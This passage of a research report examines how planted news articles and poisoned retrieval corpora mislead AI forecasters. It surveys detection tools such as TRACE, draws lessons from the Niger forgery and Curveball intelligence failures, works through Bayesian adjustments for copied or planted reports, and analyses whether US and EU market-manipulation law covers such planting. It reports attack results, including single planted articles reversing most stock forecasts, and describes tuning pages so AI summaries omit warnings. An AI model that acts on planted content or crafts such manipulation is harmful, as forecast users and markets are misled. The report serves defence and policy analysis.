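Tran and colleagues review methods that automate the search. ContextCite identifies the parts of the input that support a given statement, and AttnTrace does this with less computation by using the model's attention, the weights it gives to different words as it writes. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin look for the documents that caused a wrong answer. These tools mostly diagnose failures that somebody has already noticed, and a wrong forecast may not be noticed until the question closes.

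*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a tool that instead checks the documents before the model answers. It calculates which words in each document most influence the model's answer and raises an alarm if the same words recur across several documents. In a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. At those rates, if one question in 100 were under attack, about 6% of alarms would be real. In a speed comparison, TRACE took about one second per question on two of the three models, while RAGForensics took five to nine seconds.

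TRACE's false alarm rate rose to 39% on a small set of questions where several genuine documents supported the same answer. A forecaster would face the same situation with any major event that many outlets have covered. TRACE would also miss a single planted article, because it looks for words that recur in at least three or four documents. And it needs the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide.

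After confirming that an article is false, an operator still has to correct the forecasts that used it. If the system records the sources used for each forecast, the operator can find the affected forecasts, delete any stored copies of the article and run those forecasts again. Other forecasts may have used reprints of the same story under different headlines, so the operator has to search for the false claim as well as the article.

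## What intelligence analysts do about deception and repeated reports

Intelligence agencies dealt with planted and copied reports long before AI forecasters existed. Like an AI forecaster, an analyst reads other people's documents, often can't question the authors, and has to judge how likely something is. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US agencies twice mistook one bad source for well-supported evidence, and official inquiries later published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Analysts' manuals contain several checks against such errors, and most could be built into an AI forecaster. However, the evidence that these checks improve human judgment is weaker than their wide use suggests.

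### The Niger documents

In October 2001 the CIA reported that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq, and in February 2002 it issued a second report with more details, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. There were three such reports, all from one foreign intelligence service.

In circular reporting, several reports seem independent but have a single source. By January 2003, an official could have read the three CIA reports, a joint assessment by the US agencies that repeated the claim, and a British government paper on Iraq's search for African uranium, which together looked like broad agreement. The three CIA reports went back to one set of forged documents, and the joint assessment relied mainly on those reports for what it said about Niger.

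The forgery was easy to detect once someone examined the documents. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that an Italian journalist gave them to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, and that State Department analysts doubted them that month. The CIA officers who received copies didn't keep them or send them to headquarters, and the agency's weapons analysts didn't get a set for months. Meanwhile, the CIA kept answering officials' questions using the original reports, without mentioning the doubts.

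The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, recognized the forgery as soon as it reviewed the documents. The documents contained misspelled words and forged signatures, and one mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", though that date was a Friday. The agency's director reported the forgery to the UN Security Council on March 7, 2003, and the CIA agreed four days later.

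The British paper's claim may have had a separate origin. The Los Angeles Times (2004) printed excerpts from a British review, which concluded that several sources had reported on an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999 and that Britain didn't have the forged documents when it made its assessment. The British government claimed only that Iraq had sought uranium, not that it had bought any. An outside reader couldn't have worked out how many separate origins the reports had, because the published paper cited only unspecified "intelligence".

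### Curveball

The second error began with an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, describes how his claims reached the CIA. German intelligence interviewed him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which shared them with the CIA. The Germans translated his answers from English and Arabic into German, and the Americans worked from a translation back into English. The Germans refused to let the CIA question him or see the original transcripts.

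The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from one man, Curveball. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that other sources had corroborated the eyewitness account. Those sources were three people who had provided one report each. US officials had already declared one of them a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again two months later. Another took back his story after the invasion. No one has shown that these three reports were copied from Curveball's, so this case is less purely circular than the Niger one, but the support was still much narrower than it looked.

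No agency took responsibility for checking the man himself. The Defense Intelligence Agency saw its role as passing on his reports and left the checking to analysts. The analysts trusted the reports because they were detailed and technically plausible, although a well-informed liar's reports can be both.

Satellite images showed a wall across the route that his mobile factories supposedly used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. They suspected Iraq of deceiving them when it was their source who was doing so, and they could use their theory to explain away any evidence against his story.

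After the invasion, US forces found two suspicious trailers. Curveball saw photographs of them and said that some parts resembled those he had described. The CIA presented the trailers as evidence of the weapons program, but that evidence relied partly on Curveball, whose story it was supposed to confirm. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

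Officials still disagree about who knew of the doubts. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, said that a German representative had privately warned him in the fall of 2002 and that he had told his superiors. CIA director George Tenet and his deputy denied hearing the warning. According to Tenet, the German later said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even that milder warning should have lowered confidence in Curveball's claims.

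### Counting origins

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and each report of it has a likelihood ratio of 4. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which makes them 64 to 9, or 88%. If two of the reports copy the first, they add nothing, and the odds are 4 to 9, or 31%.

The general rule is to multiply by one ratio per origin, however many articles each origin produced:

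odds after reading = odds before × LR(origin 1) × LR(origin 2) × …

Analysts often can't tell whether reports share an origin, and even a small chance that they do matters a great deal. Suppose each report appears with probability 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Three independent reports all appear with probability 0.064 if it is true and 0.001 if it is false. For one report and its two copies, the probabilities stay at 0.4 and 0.1. If there is a 10% chance that the reports are copies, the likelihood ratio for seeing all three is

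(0.9 × 0.064 + 0.1 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 9

This gives a forecast of 50% instead of 88%. If the claim is false, the three reports are far more likely to result from copying, because three independent false reports are very rare.

A reprint adds evidence if the publisher checked the story first, but not if the publisher reprints everything. If a publisher reprints 90% of true stories and 60% of false ones, its reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is enough to raise the 31% forecast to 40%.

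### Allowing for a deceiver

As in the earlier resignation example, even a single report is weaker evidence if somebody may have planted it. Suppose a report appears with probability 0.5 when a claim is true and 0.02 when it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 25. If an adversary would also plant the report in 20% of the cases where the claim is false, its probability in those cases rises to about 0.22, and the ratio falls to about 2.3. The table starts from a 10% forecast and varies how often the adversary would plant the report:

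| Share of false cases in which someone plants the report | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 74% |
| 1% | 17 | 65% |
| 5% | 7.2 | 45% |
| 20% | 2.3 | 20% |

Even if honest reporters never made a mistake, the ratio in the last row would still be only 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. To learn more, the reader has to find evidence that the adversary would have trouble faking.

An operator would have to guess the planting rate, because there seem to be no published figures on how often people plant articles to mislead forecasters.

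### Grading the source and the report separately

The Admiralty system, which NATO forces also use, gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the numbers run from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the analyst can't judge. The version in the US Army's 2006 field manual *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* reserves a 1 for information that other independent sources confirm, so copies of one story shouldn't count as confirmation.

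Separate grades for the source's reliability and the plausibility of his claims would have helped with Curveball. The agencies' joint assessment called him "credible", apparently meaning only that his claims were technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought it meant he was reliable.

In practice, analysts don't interpret the grades consistently. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy*, gave professional analysts pairs of grades and asked how likely the information was to be accurate. The more the two grades conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with one another and the less consistently each answered when asked again. Yet having two grades should be most useful when they conflict, as with a surprising claim from a good source. The two experiments had only 25 and 27 participants.

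A program could avoid that inconsistency by giving each grade a fixed number, but the numbers would have to come from the source's track record. A new website has no track record, so it should get an F rather than an E.

US Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysis, which include describing the quality of the sources and factors such as possible deception. Directive 206 covers citations and source summary statements, which describe the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. With a good summary of the mobile-factory evidence, readers would have known that nearly all of it came from one man whom the CIA had never questioned.

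There is little evidence on whether the directives make analysts more accurate. In *Better Together*, Marcoci and colleagues (2019) tested only whether people can reliably judge if a report meets the standards in Directive 203. Fifteen raters scored 64 reports on invented problems. Individual raters agreed poorly with one another, but averaged scores were reliable, and they recommend using at least three raters. An operator who has one model check another's sourcing should probably also average several checks.

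### Competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described a method called analysis of competing hypotheses in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every plausible explanation and the evidence, then judges how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst favors the explanation with the least evidence against it, checks whether that conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence that could be wrong or deceptive, and names future events that would change the conclusion.

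Here is how it might work for a report on an obscure website that a senator has resigned:

| Evidence | She resigned | The site made a mistake | Someone planted the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article is detailed and well written | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| No other outlet has the story a day later | Surprising | Expected | Expected |
| The site is a week old | Surprising | Surprising | Expected |

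The first row is useless for choosing between the explanations, however impressive the article is. Analysts gave weight to Curveball's detailed reports for much the same reason that AI forecasters follow a well-written planted article.

The method has performed disappointingly in experiments, though it makes sense in theory. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced people's tendency to favor their first theory, but only among participants with no professional experience in analysis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just been trained in the method with analysts who hadn't. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate.

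In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that trained analysts skipped some of the method's steps, and that the method may have increased inconsistency and error. The two later papers share two authors, so they aren't fully independent confirmations.

None of these experiments seems to have included planted evidence, so they don't directly test the method against deception. A program also wouldn't skip steps out of impatience. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to assume that adding a table of hypotheses to an AI forecaster's prompt will make its forecasts more accurate.

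Simple statistics worked better in the 2018 experiment. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

### Deception checklists

In *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010), Heuer and Randolph Pherson give four checklists for detecting deception:

- **Motive, opportunity and means:** Does someone stand to gain from misleading us, and do they have a way to reach us?
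- **Past practice:** Has this adversary deceived people before, and how?
- **Control over sources:** Could the adversary be controlling or feeding the source?
- **Evaluation of evidence:** Does the important evidence hold up, including any translations, and does it agree with other sources?

Curveball would have raised concerns on most of these checks. He wanted asylum, and a CIA officer noted that he became less helpful once he no longer needed help with resettlement. His words had been translated twice, and satellite images contradicted him. The dates on the Niger documents would have been enough for them to fail the last check.

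This is easy to say in hindsight, however. Many honest sources also want asylum, and almost every true story benefits somebody. It is hard to find published trials that test whether the checklists help people detect deception without too many false alarms. A checklist can also mislead an analyst who has already decided who the deceiver is, as the wall in Curveball's story shows.

### Turning the tools into steps

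An AI forecaster could begin by tracing each claim to its first publisher, following links and credits and looking for shared quotations. He and colleagues found that fact-checking agents can sometimes trace a claim to a satirical site this way, but their attack shows that planted texts can also corrupt the answers to questions about a claim's origin. Signed articles would make tracing more reliable.

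The forecaster should next count origins and give each one a single likelihood ratio. If it can't establish that two reports are independent, it should treat them as probably sharing an origin. A shared origin isn't suspicious in itself, since every report of a company's earnings may go back to the same press release. The forecaster should check whether the source is the proper authority for the claim and whether the release is genuine.

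Counting a story's original sources instead of the articles that repeat it would limit what an attacker gains from extra articles, but one article may be enough to change a forecast. Zhang and Stadie selected stock forecasts that were large enough to act on and in the opposite direction from the one the attacker wanted. They made sure that the systems read either one planted article or three versions of the same story. Each attack reversed about 76% of the forecasts, so a forecaster also needs to allow for deception when it has only one report.

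Asking who gains from a false report helps a forecaster estimate how likely it is that someone would plant one. Before reading the news, the forecaster could set a planting rate for the question, based on how much money is bet on it and how easily an outsider could publish a convincing report. A contract with millions of dollars at stake would get a higher rate than a question nobody bets on. Setting the rate in advance prevents the forecaster from calling a report planted simply because it is surprising.

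The last step is to write down what the forecaster would expect to see if the report were false, and then search for it. For the senator, this could mean checking the legislature's list of members and looking for reports that she attended a vote after the supposed resignation. Current systems seldom question a planted event in their explanations, so they rarely begin this check.

Doubts about sourcing also have to change the forecast probability. The AIA supervisor often noted weak sourcing but almost never acted on it. A fixed rule would adjust the probability to reflect such doubts, for example by applying one likelihood ratio per original source and allowing for the chance that the content was planted.

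No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether an AI forecaster under attack does better when it counts the origins of reports, uses a planting rate or looks for signs of falsehood. Lu and Zhang came closest by telling the forecaster to distrust single-source reports, but they didn't have it work out how many origins the reports had. A fair test would include genuine scoops as well as planted articles.

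## Whether market manipulation law applies

When technical defenses fail, the law may still deter people from planting articles or punish them afterward. US law clearly covers a trader who plants a false story about a company and trades its shares. It covers event contracts less clearly, because courts disagree about how to classify them, and it mostly doesn't apply to people who never trade. No court appears to have decided a case about an article written to mislead an AI forecaster, so applying the law to such an article means reasoning from older cases.

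### False news about shares

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans the use of any "manipulative or deceptive device" in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 turns this into bans on schemes to defraud, on false or misleading statements of material fact, and on practices that would operate as a fraud "upon any person". In a case about a planted article, the SEC would have to prove four things:

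- **Falsehood:** The article was false, or misleading because of what it left out.
- **Materiality:** There was a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought the false part important. This is the Supreme Court's test from *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), and a report of a chief executive's arrest would easily pass it.
- **Intent:** The publisher meant to deceive. Appeals courts also accept extreme recklessness, but an honest mistake, like the accidental recirculation of the old United Airlines story, isn't enough.
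- **Connection to trading:** The publisher doesn't have to trade. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a federal appeals court held that it is enough to make a false statement in a way likely to influence investors.

The SEC doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the article or lost money, although investors who sue for damages do. Section 9(a) of the same act is narrower. Most of it concerns deceptive trades, such as selling shares to oneself to make a stock look busy. Its ban on false statements applies only to brokers, dealers and people who are themselves buying or selling the security, and only if they want to induce others to trade.

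Prosecutors have used these laws against fake news for decades. In August 2000, while losing money on a bet that Emulex's shares would fall, Mark Jakob wrote a fake press release about the company and sent it to a press-release service where he used to work. He made about $240,000. He later pleaded guilty to securities fraud and wire fraud and received a 44-month prison sentence.

A scheme can be illegal even if it earns almost nothing. In 2013 James Craig, who lived in Scotland, opened Twitter accounts that resembled those of two well-known research firms and posted false claims about two companies. One company's shares fell 28% before Nasdaq halted trading, and the other's fell 16%. Craig made less than $100. The SEC and federal prosecutors charged him in 2015, but the case apparently never went to trial.

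The false Fitbit filing is closer to corpus poisoning, because it was placed in a database that trading programs also read. In 2017 the authorities charged Robert Murray, a Virginia engineer, with filing a fake takeover offer for Fitbit in the SEC's public database, minutes after he bought options that would gain if the shares rose. He made about $3,100.

### The rules for futures and swaps

The Commodity Exchange Act covers futures and swaps, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces it. A swap is a contract whose payment depends on something like a price, a rate or an event. Three parts of the act could apply to a planted article:

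| Provision | What it bans | What the government must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Section 6(c)(1) and Rule 180.1 | Fraud and false statements in connection with a swap, a future or a commodity sale | The falsehood was material, and the person acted intentionally or recklessly |
| Section 6(c)(3) and Rule 180.2 | Manipulating the price of a swap, a future or a commodity | The person could influence the price, intended to make it artificial, and did so |
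| Section 9(a)(2) | Sending false reports about market information or conditions that tend to affect a commodity's price | The person knew the report was false or misleading |

The CFTC modeled Rule 180.1 on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, but Rule 180.1 also bans attempts. The ban on attempts matters because many planted articles would never reach a forecaster. To prove attempted price manipulation, the government needs to show only intent and some step toward carrying it out. Violating Section 9(a)(2) is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

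None of these provisions requires the person who plants the content to trade. Prosecutors have used the false-report ban mainly against natural gas traders who reported fake trades to the publishers of price indexes. Those cases resemble an attack on a forecaster because the traders gave false information to the organizations that calculated the indexes, which distorted numbers that other people relied on.

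A false story about a senator's resignation is less clearly a report about "market information or conditions". The act defines "commodity" to include some events that have economic consequences and are outside the control of the people trading on them. The CFTC could argue that the resignation is itself the commodity, but this would stretch a ban that courts have applied mostly to prices and trades.

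### Whether deceiving a machine counts

Michael Coscia's case is the best evidence that market manipulation law applies to planting content to manipulate AI forecasters. In 2011 he used a program that placed large futures orders and canceled them almost immediately. The orders made it look as if many people wanted to buy or sell, and other traders' programs reacted. Coscia's smaller orders on the opposite side then filled at better prices. He made about $1.4 million in ten weeks.

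A jury convicted Coscia of commodities fraud and of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. He argued on appeal that his orders were real because anyone quick enough could have accepted them. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017, reasoning that the orders were deceitful because he intended to cancel them when he placed them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The conviction stood even though many of the traders he misled were using software.

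Two later rulings seem more helpful to someone who misleads a machine. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of a crypto token, then borrowed about $110 million against it on Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by software. A jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation in 2024. In 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud. He also threw out the commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district.

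Subramanian reasoned that the platform itself had measured the collateral's market value, so Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue". Mango Markets also had no terms of service, and pressing its "borrow" button wasn't a promise to repay. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that prosecutors have appealed, arguing that the platform's algorithm was no different from the software banks use to approve loans. The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

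On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke relied on that decision when she acquitted Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who had taken about $25 million from crypto trading bots. They had attracted the bots with bait transactions, then replaced the bait with transactions that made the bots lose money. According to Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), Clarke found no material false statement, because the bait contained no promise that the bots would get a place in any particular group of transactions.

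The brothers had also signed a record with two false fields and sent it to another piece of software. The software never checked those fields, so they didn't affect what it did, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026), which relays a CoinDesk report.

Prosecutors in both cases failed to prove a material false statement, but neither judge held that a machine can't be deceived. A planted article that claims a senator has resigned when she hasn't does contain a material false statement. The forecaster reads the claim and changes its answer, unlike the software that ignored the false fields. The Supreme Court's usual test for materiality in fraud cases is whether a statement could influence the decision-maker it was addressed to. A false article written for an AI forecaster should meet that test if the forecaster's owner acts on the result.

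The rulings also depended on how unusual the markets were. Protos' *Code is Law* reports that Clarke described the Ethereum network as having "no terms of use" and lacking the safeguards of regulated markets, whereas a regulated exchange has both. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that Subramanian considered Mango Markets' design only when judging what Eisenberg did there. He judged the trading on other platforms by its effect on the wider market, and that test would probably be more relevant to an article on the open web.

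A defendant might do better to argue that the story would have fooled only a machine. For example, a reasonable investor might have dismissed Lu and Zhang's article about Tether because its analyst was obviously made up. Prosecutors could answer that many reasonable investors now rely on AI to read the news for them, so a story that misleads the AI also misleads the investors. US courts have not yet settled this. British law avoids part of the problem because, under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation to a machine even if no human is involved.

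### Where event contracts stand in December 2026

The CFTC's bans on fraud and manipulation apply most easily to event contracts if the contracts are swaps, as the agency says they are. In October 2026, ReadWrite's *Event Contracts* reported on a CFTC proposal that would expressly classify contracts on sports, politics, cultural events and weather as swaps. But several states treat sports contracts as illegal bets, and federal appeals courts disagree about who is right.

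ReadWrite's *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face State Gambling Laws* reports that the Third Circuit ruled in April that New Jersey couldn't apply its gambling laws to Kalshi's contracts, but the Ninth Circuit ruled in September that Nevada could. The Sixth Circuit then sided with Ohio and Tennessee in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), decided on September 25. Its ruling concerned temporary court orders, so the underlying cases continue.

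The Sixth Circuit held that a contract is a swap only if the event is inherently tied to a financial consequence. An interest-rate change or a debt default qualifies, according to National Law Review's *Sixth Circuit Deepens Circuit Split* (2026), but an event with only indirect financial effects doesn't. Under that test, a contract on who will win a football match probably isn't a swap. Political contracts are harder to classify, so the law is least certain for a type of question on which planted articles worked especially well in Zhang and Stadie's tests.

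The dispute has since intensified. In October, Utah charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company (Vladeck 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). In November, a Second Circuit panel refused to shield the sports contracts of Kalshi and the crypto company Coinbase from gambling regulators in New York and Connecticut while the companies' cases continue (Law360, *2nd Circ. Denies Kalshi, Coinbase Enforcement Shields*). New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's decision.

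On December 4 the CFTC approved a rule on when contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war or gaming are against the public interest. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that the rule defines "gaming" as the game itself, such as a sports match, rather than as gambling. Kalshi's top lawyer says this will help the company in court, on the argument that Congress must have meant the CFTC to oversee sports contracts if it told the agency to review contracts on games. That may persuade some judges, but since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

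A less prominent CFTC rule on data reporting for event contracts may be more useful against planted articles. The agency finalised it on November 23 (CNA, *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts*). From January 29, 2027, it will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Investigators could use those records to connect a well-timed trade with the person who planted a story.

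In February 2026, after Kalshi disciplined two users for trading on inside information, the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory stating that the agency can prosecute fraud and insider trading in event contracts. In the first week of December, the agency proposed a rule meant to protect bettors from fraud and dishonest markets. More than a dozen bills in Congress would restrict the contracts that prediction markets can offer or regulate the industry more broadly, according to Reason's *Polymarket's Alleged Fake Trades Don't Justify a Crackdown on Prediction Markets*.

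### Offshore platforms

Polymarket runs two exchanges, and the CFTC regulates only one. Under a 2022 agreement with the agency, the company has to keep US users off its offshore exchange. It later bought a licensed US exchange, which the CFTC approved in November 2025.

A case in Reason suggests how much this division matters. The Wall Street Journal found that Polymarket had paid online creators to promote $1.9 million in fake bets, some made on copies of its website. In one video, a student reacted to a supposed $100,000 win on a contract that had actually lost. According to Reason, the CFTC is unlikely to punish the company because the fake trades took place outside Polymarket's US exchange, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, is more likely to act.

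For swaps, the Commodity Exchange Act applies to foreign activity only if it has a direct and significant connection with US commerce, or if someone is evading the rules. A New Yorker who plants a story and secretly trades on the offshore exchange has carried out much of the scheme in the United States, so the CFTC would have a reasonable case. It would have a much weaker case against a trader in Paris who bets on a French election with other people outside the United States. Even if the law applies, investigators may find it hard to identify someone who trades through an anonymous crypto account.

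### The European rules

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is simpler to apply to fake news about shares. Article 15 bans market manipulation and attempts at it. Article 12 defines manipulation to include spreading information, on the internet or elsewhere, that gives or is likely to give false or misleading signals about a financial instrument's price. The publisher doesn't have to trade, but must have known, or ought to have known, that the information was false or misleading. Showing that they ought to have known is easier than proving intent or recklessness.

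This definition concerns the signal sent to the market, so it barely matters whether the content deceived a person or a machine. The ban also covers people outside the EU if the instrument trades on an EU market, so a trader in Texas who plants a false story about a company listed in Frankfurt could violate it.

Event contracts are much harder to fit into the European rules. EU law lists the financial instruments it covers, and the list includes derivatives on inflation and other official economic statistics, so a contract on next month's inflation figure could qualify. A contract on an election or a football match is less likely to, and some national regulators treat such contracts as gambling. The instrument must also trade on an EU market or be linked in price to an instrument that does. Most contracts on Polymarket's offshore exchange probably don't meet that requirement, even if they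 count as financial instruments.

### A false story and a stock trade

Suppose a trader bets that a company's shares will fall, publishes a false report that regulators are investigating the company, and profits after AI forecasters and trading agents react. This is illegal in both the United States and the EU. It is almost the same as the Emulex fraud, except that AI systems read the false report.

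Hiring someone else to publish the story doesn't protect the trader. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a person who knowingly spreads someone else's false statement, intending to defraud investors, can violate Rule 10b-5. A vendor who knew the story was false could therefore be liable along with the trader, but a press-release wire that distributed it in good faith would not be.

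The main difficulty for prosecutors is proving who wrote the story and that the writer knew it was false. Trades placed minutes before publication, as in the Fitbit case, are strong evidence of both.

### A false story and an event contract

Suppose the trader buys contracts on a Federal Reserve rate cut on a US exchange, plants a report that the Fed has called an emergency meeting, and sells after the price rises. Rule 180.1 should cover this, because the report is false and important to the price, and the contract is a swap even under the Sixth Circuit's test. But no prosecutor appears to have brought such a case over a planted article. A contract on a single company's finances may instead fall under the SEC's rules, which ban similar conduct.

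Courts disagree about whether the CFTC has authority over contracts on football matches. A prosecutor could instead charge wire fraud, which covers schemes to take money or property through material lies sent by phone or over the internet. Wire fraud law applies whether the contract is a swap or a bet. States may also have laws against cheating at gambling.

Wire fraud fits best if the trader sells overpriced contracts directly to the company whose forecaster read the planted article, because the trader has deceived the party that loses money. If other traders lose money by following the misled forecast, the deceived party is the forecaster, and federal courts disagree about whether the person deceived must also be the one who loses property. Prosecutors could reply that those traders were deceived too, since they relied on a price or forecast that the lie had changed.

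### A campaign that doesn't trade

A political campaign might plant a false story only to raise its candidate's chances in a published AI forecast. Securities law doesn't apply because no security is involved, and an AI forecast by itself isn't a commodity or a swap. Wire fraud probably doesn't apply either, because the campaign isn't trying to take anyone's money or property. The Supreme Court has held several times, most recently in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), that depriving someone of accurate information isn't enough.

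The answer could change if the campaign also wants to move the price of an event contract. The ban on price manipulation requires intent to create an artificial price, but it doesn't require a plan to profit from it. The government could argue that a campaign violates the ban if it lies to make its candidate look like the favorite on a regulated exchange. This argument is untested and depends on political contracts being swaps.

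It would also raise a free-speech problem. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices agreed that the First Amendment protects some false statements. Under the lead opinion, the government can still punish lies told to obtain money. Courts give political speech more protection, and appeals courts have struck down Ohio and Minnesota laws against false campaign claims. Anyone the story defames could still sue, but a public figure would have to prove that the campaign knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

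Consumer protection law offers little help because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, and campaign messages usually aren't commerce. Election rules may require a disclaimer on posts that a campaign pays other websites to carry, but a forecaster can still read a false story that has a disclaimer.

### True but one-sided pages

A company might instead publish accurate pages about its strengths and optimize them so that AI systems find them before any criticism. This is usually legal, because the First Amendment protects truthful advertising that isn't misleading, and companies have no general duty to publish criticism of themselves.

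The law covers half-truths. A page that reports record sales but leaves out that the company's largest customer has just canceled its contract could mislead investors even though every sentence is accurate. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company doesn't violate Rule 10b-5's ban on false statements by staying silent, but that it can by leaving out a fact if the omission makes something it did say misleading. The FTC likewise looks at the overall impression an advertisement leaves on a reasonable consumer, and competitors can sue over false or misleading advertising under the federal Lanham Act.

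The violation is clearer when the sponsor is hidden. Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 bans people from promoting a security for undisclosed pay from the company that issued it, or from a dealer or underwriter, even if everything they write is true. The SEC used this law in 2017 against people involved in the paid articles on sites such as Seeking Alpha. For ordinary products, the FTC requires endorsers to disclose their connection to the company and bans fake reviews. Those rules would cover many of the posts GEO vendors sell, if the posts promote products to US consumers.

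It is less clear how courts would treat a page that misleads only through an AI summary. A company could publish a fair page with a prominent warning and still benefit if a chatbot or forecaster repeats the page's praise but omits the warning. If the company didn't intend this, it has probably done nothing wrong. If it tested versions of the page and kept the one whose warning AI systems left out, the FTC could argue that it had designed the page to deceive people who read the summaries. That argument extends existing principles to a situation that courts don't appear to have considered.
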